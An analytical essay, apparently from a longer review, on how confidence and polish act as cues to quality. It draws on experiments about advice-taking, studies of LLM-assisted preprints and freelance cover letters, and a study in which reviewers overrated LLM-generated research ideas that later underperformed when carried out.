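| | Faces | Shapes | Shapes, in person or by message |
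|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 | 82 | 78 |
| Average confidence with strong evidence (out of 100) | 70 | 84 | 82 |
| Average confidence with weak evidence (out of 100) | 57 | 68 | 71 |
| Both chose the answer the strong evidence pointed to | 61% | 86% | 85% |
| Both chose another answer | 32% | 8% | 10% |

Pairs did better than they would have by tossing a coin to decide whose choice to follow, so the better-informed partner clearly had more influence than the other. In pilot studies, people working alone chose the right face 73% of the time with strong evidence and 7% with weak evidence. A coin toss would therefore have led pairs to the right face about 40% of the time, the average of the two, but they agreed on it 61% of the time. For the shapes, people working alone were right 90.5% of the time with strong evidence and 53% with weak evidence. A coin toss would have given about 72%,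 and pairs in the second experiment reached 86%.

The 32% figure for faces overstates how often the worse-informed partner won the argument. Pulford and colleagues counted every agreement on a wrong face as a win for that partner, but some pairs probably agreed on a wrong face because the better-informed partner had chosen it. Even people with strong evidence failed to pick the right face about a quarter of the time when they worked alone.

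It is less certain that expressed confidence persuaded people. The researchers varied the quality of each person's evidence, but did not tell anyone to sound more or less sure. They also measured confidence after the discussion, which could have changed it. Transcripts of the first experiment do show people comparing how sure they were. In one pair, a participant gave a figure of 75 to 80, and the partner replied that this was much higher and agreed to go with that answer. In the third experiment, however, people in the message condition seldom discussed their confidence, yet they did as well as those who talked face to face.

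They may have relied on timing. The partner with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and people who more often suggested an answer first also persuaded their partners more often. The correlation was 0.40 when they had strong evidence and 0.43 when they had weak evidence. Suggesting an answer first is a useful cue on average, but it can also help someone who knows very little to persuade a partner. When they had weak evidence, participants who described themselves as more dominant also persuaded their partners more often.

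Pulford and colleagues suggest that people rely more on confidence when they have trouble putting their reasons into words. It is hard to explain why one shape looks slightly bigger, but partners could argue at length about a suspect's ears or eyebrows. They also cite Trouche and colleagues (2014), who studied problems with demonstrable answers. Someone who knows the right answer to such a problem can sometimes persuade others with good arguments, without sounding especially confident. This suggests a confident tone should matter less when a reviewer checks a step of a proof than when a panel guesses whether a research idea will work out.

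### What happens when a confident source is wrong

Unlike the partners in these experiments, advisers often have something to gain by exaggerating. Price and Stone (2004), whose work Pulford and colleagues discuss, found that people making stock market choices preferred overconfident financial advisers. They argue that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Much of this research used imaginary decisions with no money at stake, so it is probably better evidence of whom people find impressive than of whom they would trust with their savings.

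An adviser is overconfident if he claims to be more certain than his record justifies. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, so a well-calibrated adviser who says "90% sure" is right nine times out of ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two advisers are each right 70% of the time, but one says he is 70% sure and the other says 90%. Checking their advice costs $10, and acting on wrong advice costs $50. The expected loss from not checking is

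0.3 × $50 = $15

for either adviser, so checking is worthwhile. But a client who believes the second adviser will calculate

0.1 × $50 = $5

and skip the check. The two advisers are equally accurate, and the overconfident one does harm by making a sensible precaution look unnecessary.

People can lose faith in a confident source once they catch it in a mistake. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes an experiment by Tenney and colleagues (2011) in which adults and children aged five and six heard two witnesses disagree about which boy had hit a ball through a window. Both witnesses were sure whom they had seen and that the weather had been sunny. One was also sure the ball was red, while the other thought it might have been blue. At first, both adults and children tended to believe the witness who was sure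 of everything. The researchers then revealed that the weather had been sunny but the ball was white, so both witnesses had made the same number of mistakes. Adults now favored the witness who had been unsure about the ball, while the children still favored the one who had been sure of everything.

Adults also stuck with the more confident witness when the researchers gave them an extra mental task. This supports the idea from the opening section that people rely more on surface cues when they have less capacity to think. It is also more direct evidence than truth judgments in fast tests. The distracted adults had the information they needed to discount the witness's confidence but seem not to have used it.

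Birch and colleagues studied 662 children aged 3 to 12, and their results suggest that people learn to distrust unjustified confidence before they learn to credit justified hesitation. By about four, children preferred a confident person who had seen what was in a box to an equally confident person who had not. But even at seven and eight, they gave no extra credit to someone whose hesitation was justified because she hadn't seen inside. If adults keep some of this asymmetry, they might penalize an author for overconfidence, when they notice it, more than they reward one for admitting real doubts. The adults in Tenney's experiment did reward hedging, but only after they learned about the other witness's mistake.

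### How much weight people give to advice

People tend to favour their own judgment rather than simply defer to whoever sounds most certain. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman, 2026), 203 people estimated how many animals were in a picture, and 213 others predicted state results in the 2020 US presidential election. Each person then saw another participant's estimate and confidence and could revise their own answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the other person) to 1 (copying them), people moved by an average of 0.37 in the first task and 0.30 in the second. All else being equal, the best strategy would have been to average the two estimates, a score of 0.5.

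A confident peer had the most influence on people who were unsure. In the animal task, a peer's high confidence increased the adjustment by 0.12 when participants' own confidence was low and by 0.05 when it was high. For the election, the increases were 0.08 and 0.05. In the animal task, unsure people with a confident peer moved on average halfway to the peer's estimate, about as far as they should have if the two estimates were equally good. Reviewers outside their own field are probably unsure too, which would make them more open to good advice but also easier for an overconfident expert to sway.

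Participants in these experiments received no feedback until the end, so they could not learn whether a peer's confidence predicted accuracy. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, gave people many chances to learn this. Across two experiments, 89 participants watched clouds of moving dots for half a second at a time and judged which way most of the coherently moving dots were going. They rated the probability that they were right, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct direction. Each participant did this 54 times with each of seven advisers.

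The researchers built seven advisers from each participant's own performance. Two differed from the participant in accuracy, one 20 percentage points higher and the other 20 points lower. Two were as accurate as the participant, but their average confidence was 20 points higher or lower. Two differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the last matched the participant in every respect.

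An adviser's confidence can be too high on average and still help listeners tell good answers from bad. If an adviser says 90% when right and 70% when wrong, a listener can learn which answers to trust. Another adviser might always say 60% and be right 60% of the time. That adviser is perfectly calibrated, but the stated confidence doesn't help a listener tell which answers are wrong. In lens model terms, the first adviser's confidence has high cue validity from one answer to the next, and the second's has none.

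Zonca and colleagues compared participants with a statistical model that used Bayes' rule to work out the best final answer from the information each participant had. In the first experiment, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. But participants gave it an average weight of only 0.36, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Participants also estimated the two as nearly equal, at 56% for the advisers and 55% for themselves. With the more accurate adviser, they improved by 16 points but ended up 12 points below the model and 6 below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy the adviser's answers.

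The table shows how strongly the weight participants gave to advice depended on each difference between them and the adviser. The model's figures follow from the gaps Zonca and colleagues report.

| Difference between adviser and participant | Participants | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Average confidence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Confidence in this answer, compared with each one's average | 0.51 | 0.72 |

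If an adviser is 20 points more accurate than the participant, the participant gives the advice about 0.06 more weight (0.2 × 0.29), while the model gives it 0.17 more. Participants also give about 0.06 more weight to an adviser who is 20 points more confident on average. They responded to an adviser's general confidence about as strongly as to accuracy, even though they got feedback on every answer. But they made too little use of differences in confidence from one answer to the next, even when the adviser's confidence was a good guide to accuracy.

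Relying too much on the overconfident adviser did little harm. Participants finished 3 points below the model with that adviser, which was not a statistically significant gap, and a significant 4 points below it with the underconfident one. This is probably because two errors partly canceled out. Participants generally gave advice too little weight, so the extra weight they gave the overconfident adviser may have brought them closer to the right amount. They finished 8 points below the model with the adviser whose confidence best distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

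In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues showed participants their own and the adviser's accuracy, average confidence and ability to tell right answers from wrong before they started working with the adviser. Participants still made the errors; they had the information they needed but did not apply it well from one answer to the next. Telling a reviewer that a source is overconfident may therefore help less than correcting the source's confidence figures before the reviewer sees them.

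The task was very simple, and the artificial advisers had no motive to deceive. Participants had also seen the dots themselves, so they had already formed their own impression. A panel member reading a proposal on an unfamiliar subject may not have one, and might well defer to a confident author more than these participants deferred to the advisers.

### When confidence is informative

Confidence is a better cue when the speaker and listener want the same thing. The partners in Pulford's study did, and confidence helped them settle on the better-informed person's answer. A grant applicant wants the money whether or not the idea is the best available, so the panel has less reason to rely on the applicant's confidence. A colleague who will have to maintain a program alongside the reviewer has less reason to exaggerate how well it works.

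Feedback lets listeners learn how far to trust a particular person's confidence. Adults stopped favoring the overconfident witness once they learned about her mistake, and Pulford and colleagues cite research in which financial advisers and other sources became less persuasive when people saw evidence that they were overconfident. But Zonca's participants received feedback on every trial and still gave too much weight to average confidence. Feedback seems to help most when it exposes a specific mistake that someone made confidently.

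Speakers also have more reason to be honest if overstating their confidence costs them something. One way to arrange this is to score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser believes a claim is 70% likely to be true. If she says 70%, her expected score is

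0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If she says 90%, it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

She therefore does better on average by stating what she believes. The risk to her reputation can have a similar effect, but only if someone eventually finds out whether she was right. With unfinished work, people may not find out for years, if ever, and an overconfident author may get the grant in the meantime. The same problem affects assertive chatbot answers that nobody checks.

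## Polished mock-ups, manuscripts and applications

Anyone can sound confident with almost no effort, but polish has usually taken work. People who see a realistic drawing of a building or a letter written for a particular job may therefore infer that its author is serious and capable, or that the project is nearly finished. With language models, some kinds of polish now take almost no work, and researchers have begun to measure how this affects people who relied on polish as evidence.

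### Designs that look unfinished

Designers sometimes want a draft to look rough. Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, gave a questionnaire to about 150 German architects and architecture students, and 54 replied. They saw a pencil-like sketch, a precise line drawing and a shaded image of the same design, all generated by computer from a single model. The table gives the answers of the respondents who regularly used design software, about two thirds of the total.

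| | Sketch | Line drawing | Shaded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would show a client as a first draft | 53% | 33% | 22% |
| Would show a client as the final design | 8% | 50% | 42% |

Those who chose the sketch for a first draft said it made clear that the design was preliminary and kept attention off details they had not yet settled. Of the software users, 69% said they would draw corrections directly on the sketch, but only 33% would do so on the shaded image. However, they found the line drawing easier to understand than the sketch.

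Joel Spolsky's *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed* (2002), an essay on his software blog, describes a web program he demonstrated to clients as a consultant. It did almost everything it was supposed to do, but it was in plain black and white because the graphic designer had not finished. The clients spent the whole meeting complaining about how it looked, which took about a day to fix. Spolsky also warns of the opposite mistake, in which clients see a beautiful mock-up of the screens, think the program is almost done, and then wonder why nothing seems to happen for the next year. By his estimate, the visible part of a program is less than 1% of the work. He advises programmers to make unfinished parts look unfinished, for instance by using scrawls as icons until the buttons work.

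Spolsky's story includes some comic exaggeration, but experiments support the idea that looks affect judgments of other qualities. In *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, Kudrowitz, Te and Wallace (2012) had four people of differing skill draw the same four ideas for a toaster. Then 360 reviewers ranked the ideas by creativity, each looking at one sketch of each idea. Reviewers were more likely to rank an idea first if they saw a well-drawn sketch of it. In *The influence of design aesthetics in usability testing*, Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) asked 60 teenagers to carry out tasks on one of two versions of a simulated mobile phone. Both versions worked identically, but one looked much more appealing. Those who used the appealing version rated the phone as more usable, even though they had just tried it.

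A rough appearance is not enough to make people critical, however. In *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues tested three designs for a home thermostat, drawn in marker on index cards. Of 48 participants, 36 tried one design and 12 tried all three. Although the designs were obviously unfinished, participants who saw only one gave it high marks.

| Average score out of 10 | Seen alone | Seen with the other two |
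|---|---|---|
| Round dials | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Timelines and sliders | 7.9 | 6.9 |

The difference for the drop-down lists was not statistically significant. In the recordings the researchers analyzed, people made less than half as many positive comments about a design when they had also seen the other two. None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it, while three of the 12 who saw all three rejected one.

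Tohidi and colleagues suspect that people don't want to disappoint an experimenter who seems committed to a design. Alternatives may also give people a standard to judge by, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Comparing designs seems to have had an effect that a rough appearance alone did not, but it didn't help people improve the designs, since those who saw all three made no more substantial suggestions. Tohidi and colleagues also cite several earlier studies where rough and realistic prototypes gave comparable information about usability, so polish does not distort every kind of test.

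### When polish is a costly signal

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an activity can be informative even if it is useless in itself. Capable people only have to find it cheaper than others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two freelancers value their time at 20 cents a minute and want a job that is worth $100 to either of them. A letter tailored to the job raises the chance of getting it by one percentage point, so writing one brings an expected gain of

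0.01 × $100 = $1.00

The skilled freelancer understands the job quickly and needs two minutes for the letter, which costs 40 cents. The unskilled one needs eight minutes, which costs $1.60. Only the skilled freelancer comes out ahead by writing it, so an employer who favors tailored letters will tend to hire skilled people. This works as long as

cost to the skilled < gain from the letter < cost to the unskilled

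Now suppose a language model writes the letter in half a minute for either of them, at a cost of 10 cents. Both send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart, just as polish stopped distinguishing right from wrong chatbot answers in the opening example. Even halving the original costs, to 20 and 80 cents, would make a tailored letter worthwhile for both. If employers then stop rewarding such letters, the skilled freelancer loses a way to stand out.

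For the same reason, attractive screens are a poor guide to a program's progress. Drawing them takes about as much work whether or not there is a working program behind them.

Polish and quality could become less closely related after language models arrive for two reasons. The same people may now produce polish that no longer reflects their effort or skill, or the mix of writers may have changed, perhaps because weaker applicants who used to stay away now apply. Both changes leave a judge who can't tell the writers apart worse off, but only the first means that polish has stopped revealing something about a given person. Researchers need to follow the same people over time to distinguish between the two explanations.

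### Scientific manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. To detect the use of language models, they compared the wording of each abstract with human abstracts from before 2023 and with a language model's rewrites of those abstracts. They measured how complex the writing was by the length of its sentences and words. Long words and sentences make a text harder to read, so complexity is nearly the opposite of fluency, but it can make the author sound expert.

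The researchers judged the quality of preprints posted since 2023 by whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published this way if they showed no signs of language model use, but less likely if they did. This reversal appeared in all three archives they studied, and promotional language showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared among 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference, where the researchers could use referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers.

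Both measures of quality depend on referees, who read the prose along with the research. If referees admired complex writing by people but disliked ChatGPT's typical style, the relationship between complex writing and measured quality would reverse even if the research were equally good. The study therefore can't fully separate a change in what complex writing indicates about the research from a change in how referees react to it. A stronger test would measure quality by something that doesn't depend on the writing, such as whether the findings hold up.

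The study also doesn't establish how much the reversal depends on who uses language models. It compares papers written with and without the models, and Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that authors who use them may differ from those who don't. Among assisted papers, complex writing may partly be a sign that authors left the model's text unedited, and those authors may also take less care over their research.

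The mix of papers also changed. After authors started using a language model, they posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar authors who had not, depending on the archive. In the biology archive, the increase was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Many authors in the first group probably write in a second language, and their English may never have been a good guide to their science. An editor with a mixed pile of manuscripts has good reason to give complex prose less weight, but the study doesn't show that the same author's prose has become less informative.

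### Job applications

Hiring offers a better test, because employers eventually see the work. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analyzed about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consisted of a price and a short letter.

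A language model graded the letters on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and applicants who reused an earlier letter almost unchanged got no credit for it. In a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

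| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | 0.0 percentage points |

Before ChatGPT, better letters predicted five-star results, meaning that the worker completed the job and the employer gave the highest rating. By 2024, they no longer did. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 earlier, but its margin of error of about half a percentage point either way is too small to hide a relationship as strong as the earlier one.

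Employers had adjusted, but perhaps not enough, since a better letter still helped an applicant as much as a $15 price cut. But we only know the results for people who were hired. An employer who chooses someone with a poor letter has probably seen something else to like, which can make letters look less informative than they are. So letters may still have been somewhat informative in 2024.

The mix of applicants did change after ChatGPT. The share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. But Galdin and Silbert also compared letters by the same worker. Before ChatGPT, a worker who spent longer on a letter tended to write a better one. After the site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, letters written with the tool tended to score lower when a worker spent longer on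 them. For letters written without the tool, spending longer was still associated with higher scores, but less strongly than before.

The reversal occurs within the same worker's letters, so an influx of new applicants cannot explain it. This is the best evidence here that a cue lost validity, at least as a sign of effort. Effort still mattered, because the time a worker spent on an application predicted a five-star result about as well in 2024 as before. But employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter. The drop in how well letters predicted results is less clear evidence, because the people hired in the two periods were mostly different and some of the drop may reflect the new mix of workers.

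Galdin and Silbert also modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Employers lost almost nothing overall, because they paid lower wages.

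### How employers adapted

Cui, Dias and Ye studied the introduction of the website's writing tool more closely in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, revised November 2026). They analyzed 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the researchers could compare changes among workers with and without access. They measured tailoring by how much of the job post's distinctive wording a letter shared. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it helped most among workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored. The tool therefore narrowed the differences in tailoring that employers had relied on.

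After the writing tool arrived, the relationship between tailoring a cover letter and hearing from the employer weakened by 52%. This estimate compares letters by the same worker, so a change in who applied can't easily explain it. The relationship weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers couldn't check who had used the tool. They seem to have discounted tailored letters in general, including those people wrote themselves, though the larger drop for letters written with the tool suggests that they sometimes recognized its writing.

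These figures measure how much people relied on a cue. Cui and colleagues did not test whether tailored letters had become worse predictors of good work. They found that workers completed about the same share of jobs as before, which is mildly reassuring, but a completed job may still have been done badly. Cui and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), which found that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

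Polished language may never have been much of a signal of ability on this site. Galdin and Silbert found that, before ChatGPT, employers favored tailored letters but showed no clear preference for general qualities such as good English and a professional tone. Cui and colleagues also discuss a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. If employers had been using good grammar to identify able workers, we would expect the corrected applications to have led to some disappointing hires. Clear writing may have helped mainly by making applicants' skills easier to see.

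Employers on Freelancer.com changed their behavior within a month of the tool's introduction, although most hire for one-off tasks and rarely get to learn from a series of results. People may therefore be able to discount a cue without much feedback if they know it has become easy to produce. Employers could have heard about ChatGPT or noticed that unusually many letters were well tailored. Experience also seems to have helped, since tailoring lost 51% of its influence among employers who had recently hired for similar work and 29% among the rest.

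Some applicants edited the tool's draft. When an applicant edited for 3.2 minutes longer (one standard deviation), the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. This doesn't show that editing caused the offers. It may have improved the letters, but applicants may also have spent more time on jobs that suited them.

Employers also turned to evidence that a language model can't easily produce. An applicant's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews on the site, became 22% more influential in employers' decisions about whom to contact. Kusumegi and colleagues expect something similar in science, with editors relying more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would favor established researchers and give newcomers who do excellent work one less way to show it.

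## Research proposals scored before and after the research was done

Research funders cannot see what the projects they rejected would have produced. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this problem in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took 43 ideas that experts had already scored as written proposals, had researchers carry out all of them, and then asked experts to score the results. People wrote 19 of the ideas and a language model wrote the other 24, so the study also tests whether reviewers judged both kinds equally well.

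### How the proposals came about

The ideas and their first scores came from an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers paid 49 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one proposal each. Each proposal had to be about prompting (finding better ways to instruct a language model) and address one of seven topics, such as bias or mathematics.

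A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, wrote competing proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, and removing near-duplicates left only about 200. The system ranked proposals by repeatedly prompting the model to pick the better of two. The researchers tested one set of proposals that the system ranked highest and another that Si picked by hand from its output.

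The researchers also tried to keep writing style from affecting the comparison. Everyone filled in the same template, with fields for the motivation, the method and a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the content of the human ones hadn't changed. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the model's were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Polished prose is therefore unlikely to explain any difference in scores, unlike with the manuscripts and job applications in the previous section. If reviewers overrated the model's proposals, it was probably because the content seemed plausible. But the model's proposals were also longer, at about 1,180 words compared with 902, and the extra detail may have made them look more thorough.

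In the ideation study, 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had written each proposal. For novelty, on a 1–10 scale, they rated the model's two sets of proposals 5.62 and 5.78 and the human proposals 4.86, a significant difference. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with how exciting they found an idea, but only at 0.10 with how feasible they thought it was.

The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gave 71.9% for conference submissions about language models, whose reviewers could see experimental results.

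### The scores before and after

For the execution study, 43 researchers named the topics they preferred, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each an idea written by a human or a model. The researchers had three months and worked 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and they handed in their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

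| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The first reviewers had to predict how effective a method would be, while the later ones could see the results. On the later form, a 3 for effectiveness meant the method did about as well as existing ones, and a 5 meant mixed results with small gains. The average human idea scored close to 5, as the first reviewers had predicted. The average model idea scored lower, although they had predicted it would do much better.

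Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones, and the model's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. Human ideas finished ahead on all four, but none of these final differences is significant when each idea counts once. The differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score are significant if each review counts separately. Counting each idea once is the safer test, because reviews of the same project are not independent and a failed experiment can lower all of its scores together.

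A little arithmetic shows why the falls can differ significantly when the final scores do not. For effectiveness, the difference between the two falls is

(6.00 − 4.13) − (4.83 − 4.78) = 1.82

The same four numbers in another order give

(6.00 − 4.83) + (4.78 − 4.13) = 1.17 + 0.65 = 1.82

Nearly two thirds of the difference is therefore the lead the model's ideas had before anyone ran an experiment. The study is good evidence that reviewers overrated the model's ideas compared with the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

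### What the reviewers missed

Reviewers of the proposals had no results to judge, so some assumed the results would be good. One wrote of a model-written idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," but added that the method might well not work. Another said that if the experiments showed significant improvements, an idea would be "exciting enough to get published". Both reviewers replaced the question of whether the idea would work with the easier question of how good the paper would be if it did. Kahneman and Klein describe this kind of substitution, but these reviewers made it openly.

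Once there were results, nearly all reviewers took them into account. One justified a low score for a model-written idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" by noting that "the method does not show marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach." Reviewers also looked more closely at how the researchers had tested each idea. They complained that one project used different measures from earlier work, that another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed too much computing.

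Si and colleagues say that reviewers of the proposals almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and high costs. This may be too strong, because the ideation study lists both among the common complaints about the model's proposals. Reviewers seem to have noticed these problems in some proposals but given them little weight. In a proposal, a missing comparison may look like something the researchers can add later, but in a finished paper it leaves the main claim unsupported.

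The model's ideas also lost about a point for novelty, even though whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works. Writing out a vague method in full may have revealed how much it resembled earlier ones. But changes in novelty and overall scores correlated at 0.81, so disappointing results may also have made reviewers think less of everything about a project. If so, a general impression influenced the later scores too, which makes them an imperfect measure of how good the ideas were.

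### How well early scores predicted later ones

In the lens model, a proposal's score is a cue to how the project will turn out, and the cue's validity is the correlation between scores given before and after the research was done. For effectiveness, this correlation was 0.17 among the model's ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For overall scores, it was −0.09 among the model's ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. The strongest correlation on any measure was −0.32, for excitement among the model's ideas, so proposals rated more exciting tended to lead to papers rated less exciting. Taken at face value, these correlations imply that a funder who picked the highest-scoring proposals would have done little better than one who picked at random.

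The samples are too small to be sure of that. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to differ significantly from zero, and none of these does. A correlation of 0.17 in a sample of that size is compatible with a real value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also makes correlations look weaker than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability before × reliability after)

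Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between ideas rather than from which reviewers scored them. If it were 0.4 before the research and 0.6 after (invented numbers), the observed correlation would be the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.4 × 0.6, which is about 0.49. A true correlation of 0.35 would then appear as 0.17. Early scores may therefore have been somewhat informative, especially if a panel could average many more reviews.

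Experts did no better on an easier question in another study. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results and asked experts which method had done better. Five researchers familiar with the topic judged each of 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes each per pair. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. When the more mathematically complex idea had done worse, its complexity often misled them. Rewriting every proposal in the same style would not remove this complexity, because it is part of the idea itself.

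However, Wen and colleagues found that the descriptions held useful information. They trained GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known outcomes and let it consult older papers. The model was then right on 64.4% of the pairs the experts had judged and on 77% of a full test set of 1,585 pairs. Without this training it did no better than chance. The training may have worked because it gave the model thousands of past cases with known results, which reviewers of proposals usually lack.

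The trained model also judged ideas from the execution study, each paired with the standard method it was meant to improve on. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), which could easily be luck. The evidence that the execution study's proposals contained useful cues is therefore much weaker than the evidence from published papers.

### Could something else explain the fall?

An idea with an unusually high score often got generous reviewers by chance, so a second group will tend to score it lower. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Since the model's ideas started higher, they might have fallen further even if reviewers didn't tend to overrate them.

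The ideation study lets us estimate how much this matters, because it scored many more proposals than researchers later carried out. In that larger pool, the model's two sets averaged 5.48 and 5.57 for expected effectiveness, or about 5.5, and the human proposals averaged 5.10. The model's ideas that researchers carried out had scored above their pool's average, at 6.00, and the human ones below theirs, at 4.83. Suppose that both departures were pure luck, so that new reviewers of the same proposals would have given 5.5 and 5.10. The falls would then have been

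5.5 − 4.13 = 1.37 for the model's ideas

5.10 − 4.78 = 0.32 for the human ideas

The difference between them is 1.05 points instead of 1.82, so regression to the mean could account for at most about two fifths of the gap. It can't explain the rest in the same way, because nobody used the reviewers' scores to choose the proposals in the pool. Still, with only 43 ideas, a difference of 1.05 might not be statistically significant.

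The way the system chose its proposals may also help explain why reviewers overrated them. It picked the most promising-looking ideas from about 200 per topic, and the more candidates there are, the more likely the winner is to look better than it is. The human participants submitted one idea each. Most had thought of it on the spot, and on average they ranked it around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The same selection effect would probably occur in any system that chooses among many ideas by how good they sound.

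The researchers who carried out the ideas may also have spoiled some of them. They made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each of the model's. All the changes were to the experiments, such as replacing an unsuitable dataset, and some probably helped. But for six of the model's ideas, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluation with automatic evaluation to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one of these proposals for planning to consult native speakers of different languages, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that no person had checked the results.

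When Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the difference between the falls in overall score hardly changed, from 1.35 to 1.38 points. Reviewers also rated both kinds of project about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10) and gave their code the same score for quality. The researchers spent less time on the model's ideas, 94 hours against 113, which may have disadvantaged those ideas slightly.

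The second reviewers may have been stricter, but that alone would not explain why the model's ideas lost 1.35 points more than the human ideas. The human ideas lost 0.63 points overall while their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness stayed almost the same, which suggests that reviewers held a finished paper to a higher standard than a proposal. The reviewers did not know which ideas came from the model, so a stricter standard would have lowered both groups about equally unless the model's ideas had more of the weaknesses that it exposed. In that case, the first reviewers had missed those weaknesses.

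### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the gap. More recent studies have looked at parts of the question, but none discussed here had people score proposals and then carried them out.

In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals by six language models and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. The oldest model, Llama 4 Scout, wrote much weaker proposals than the others. Without those, the proposals averaged 64 for presentation, slightly above the papers' 62.5, but 53 for expected success, compared with the papers' 71. These reviewers evidently did not take good presentation as a sign that an idea would work.

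The judges may have had other reasons to doubt the proposals, however. They identified 86% of the proposals as written by AI (and mistook 39% of the papers for AI writing), so they could have marked down whatever they thought a model had written. The papers also had an advantage on any question about success, because they described research that people had completed and chosen to write up. Nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the scores for expected success are again forecasts.

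Newer models also often propose connecting separate lines of research. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for new ideas. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were of this kind, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. Such proposals may seem plausible because each half is already familiar, but the study did not measure how well they worked.

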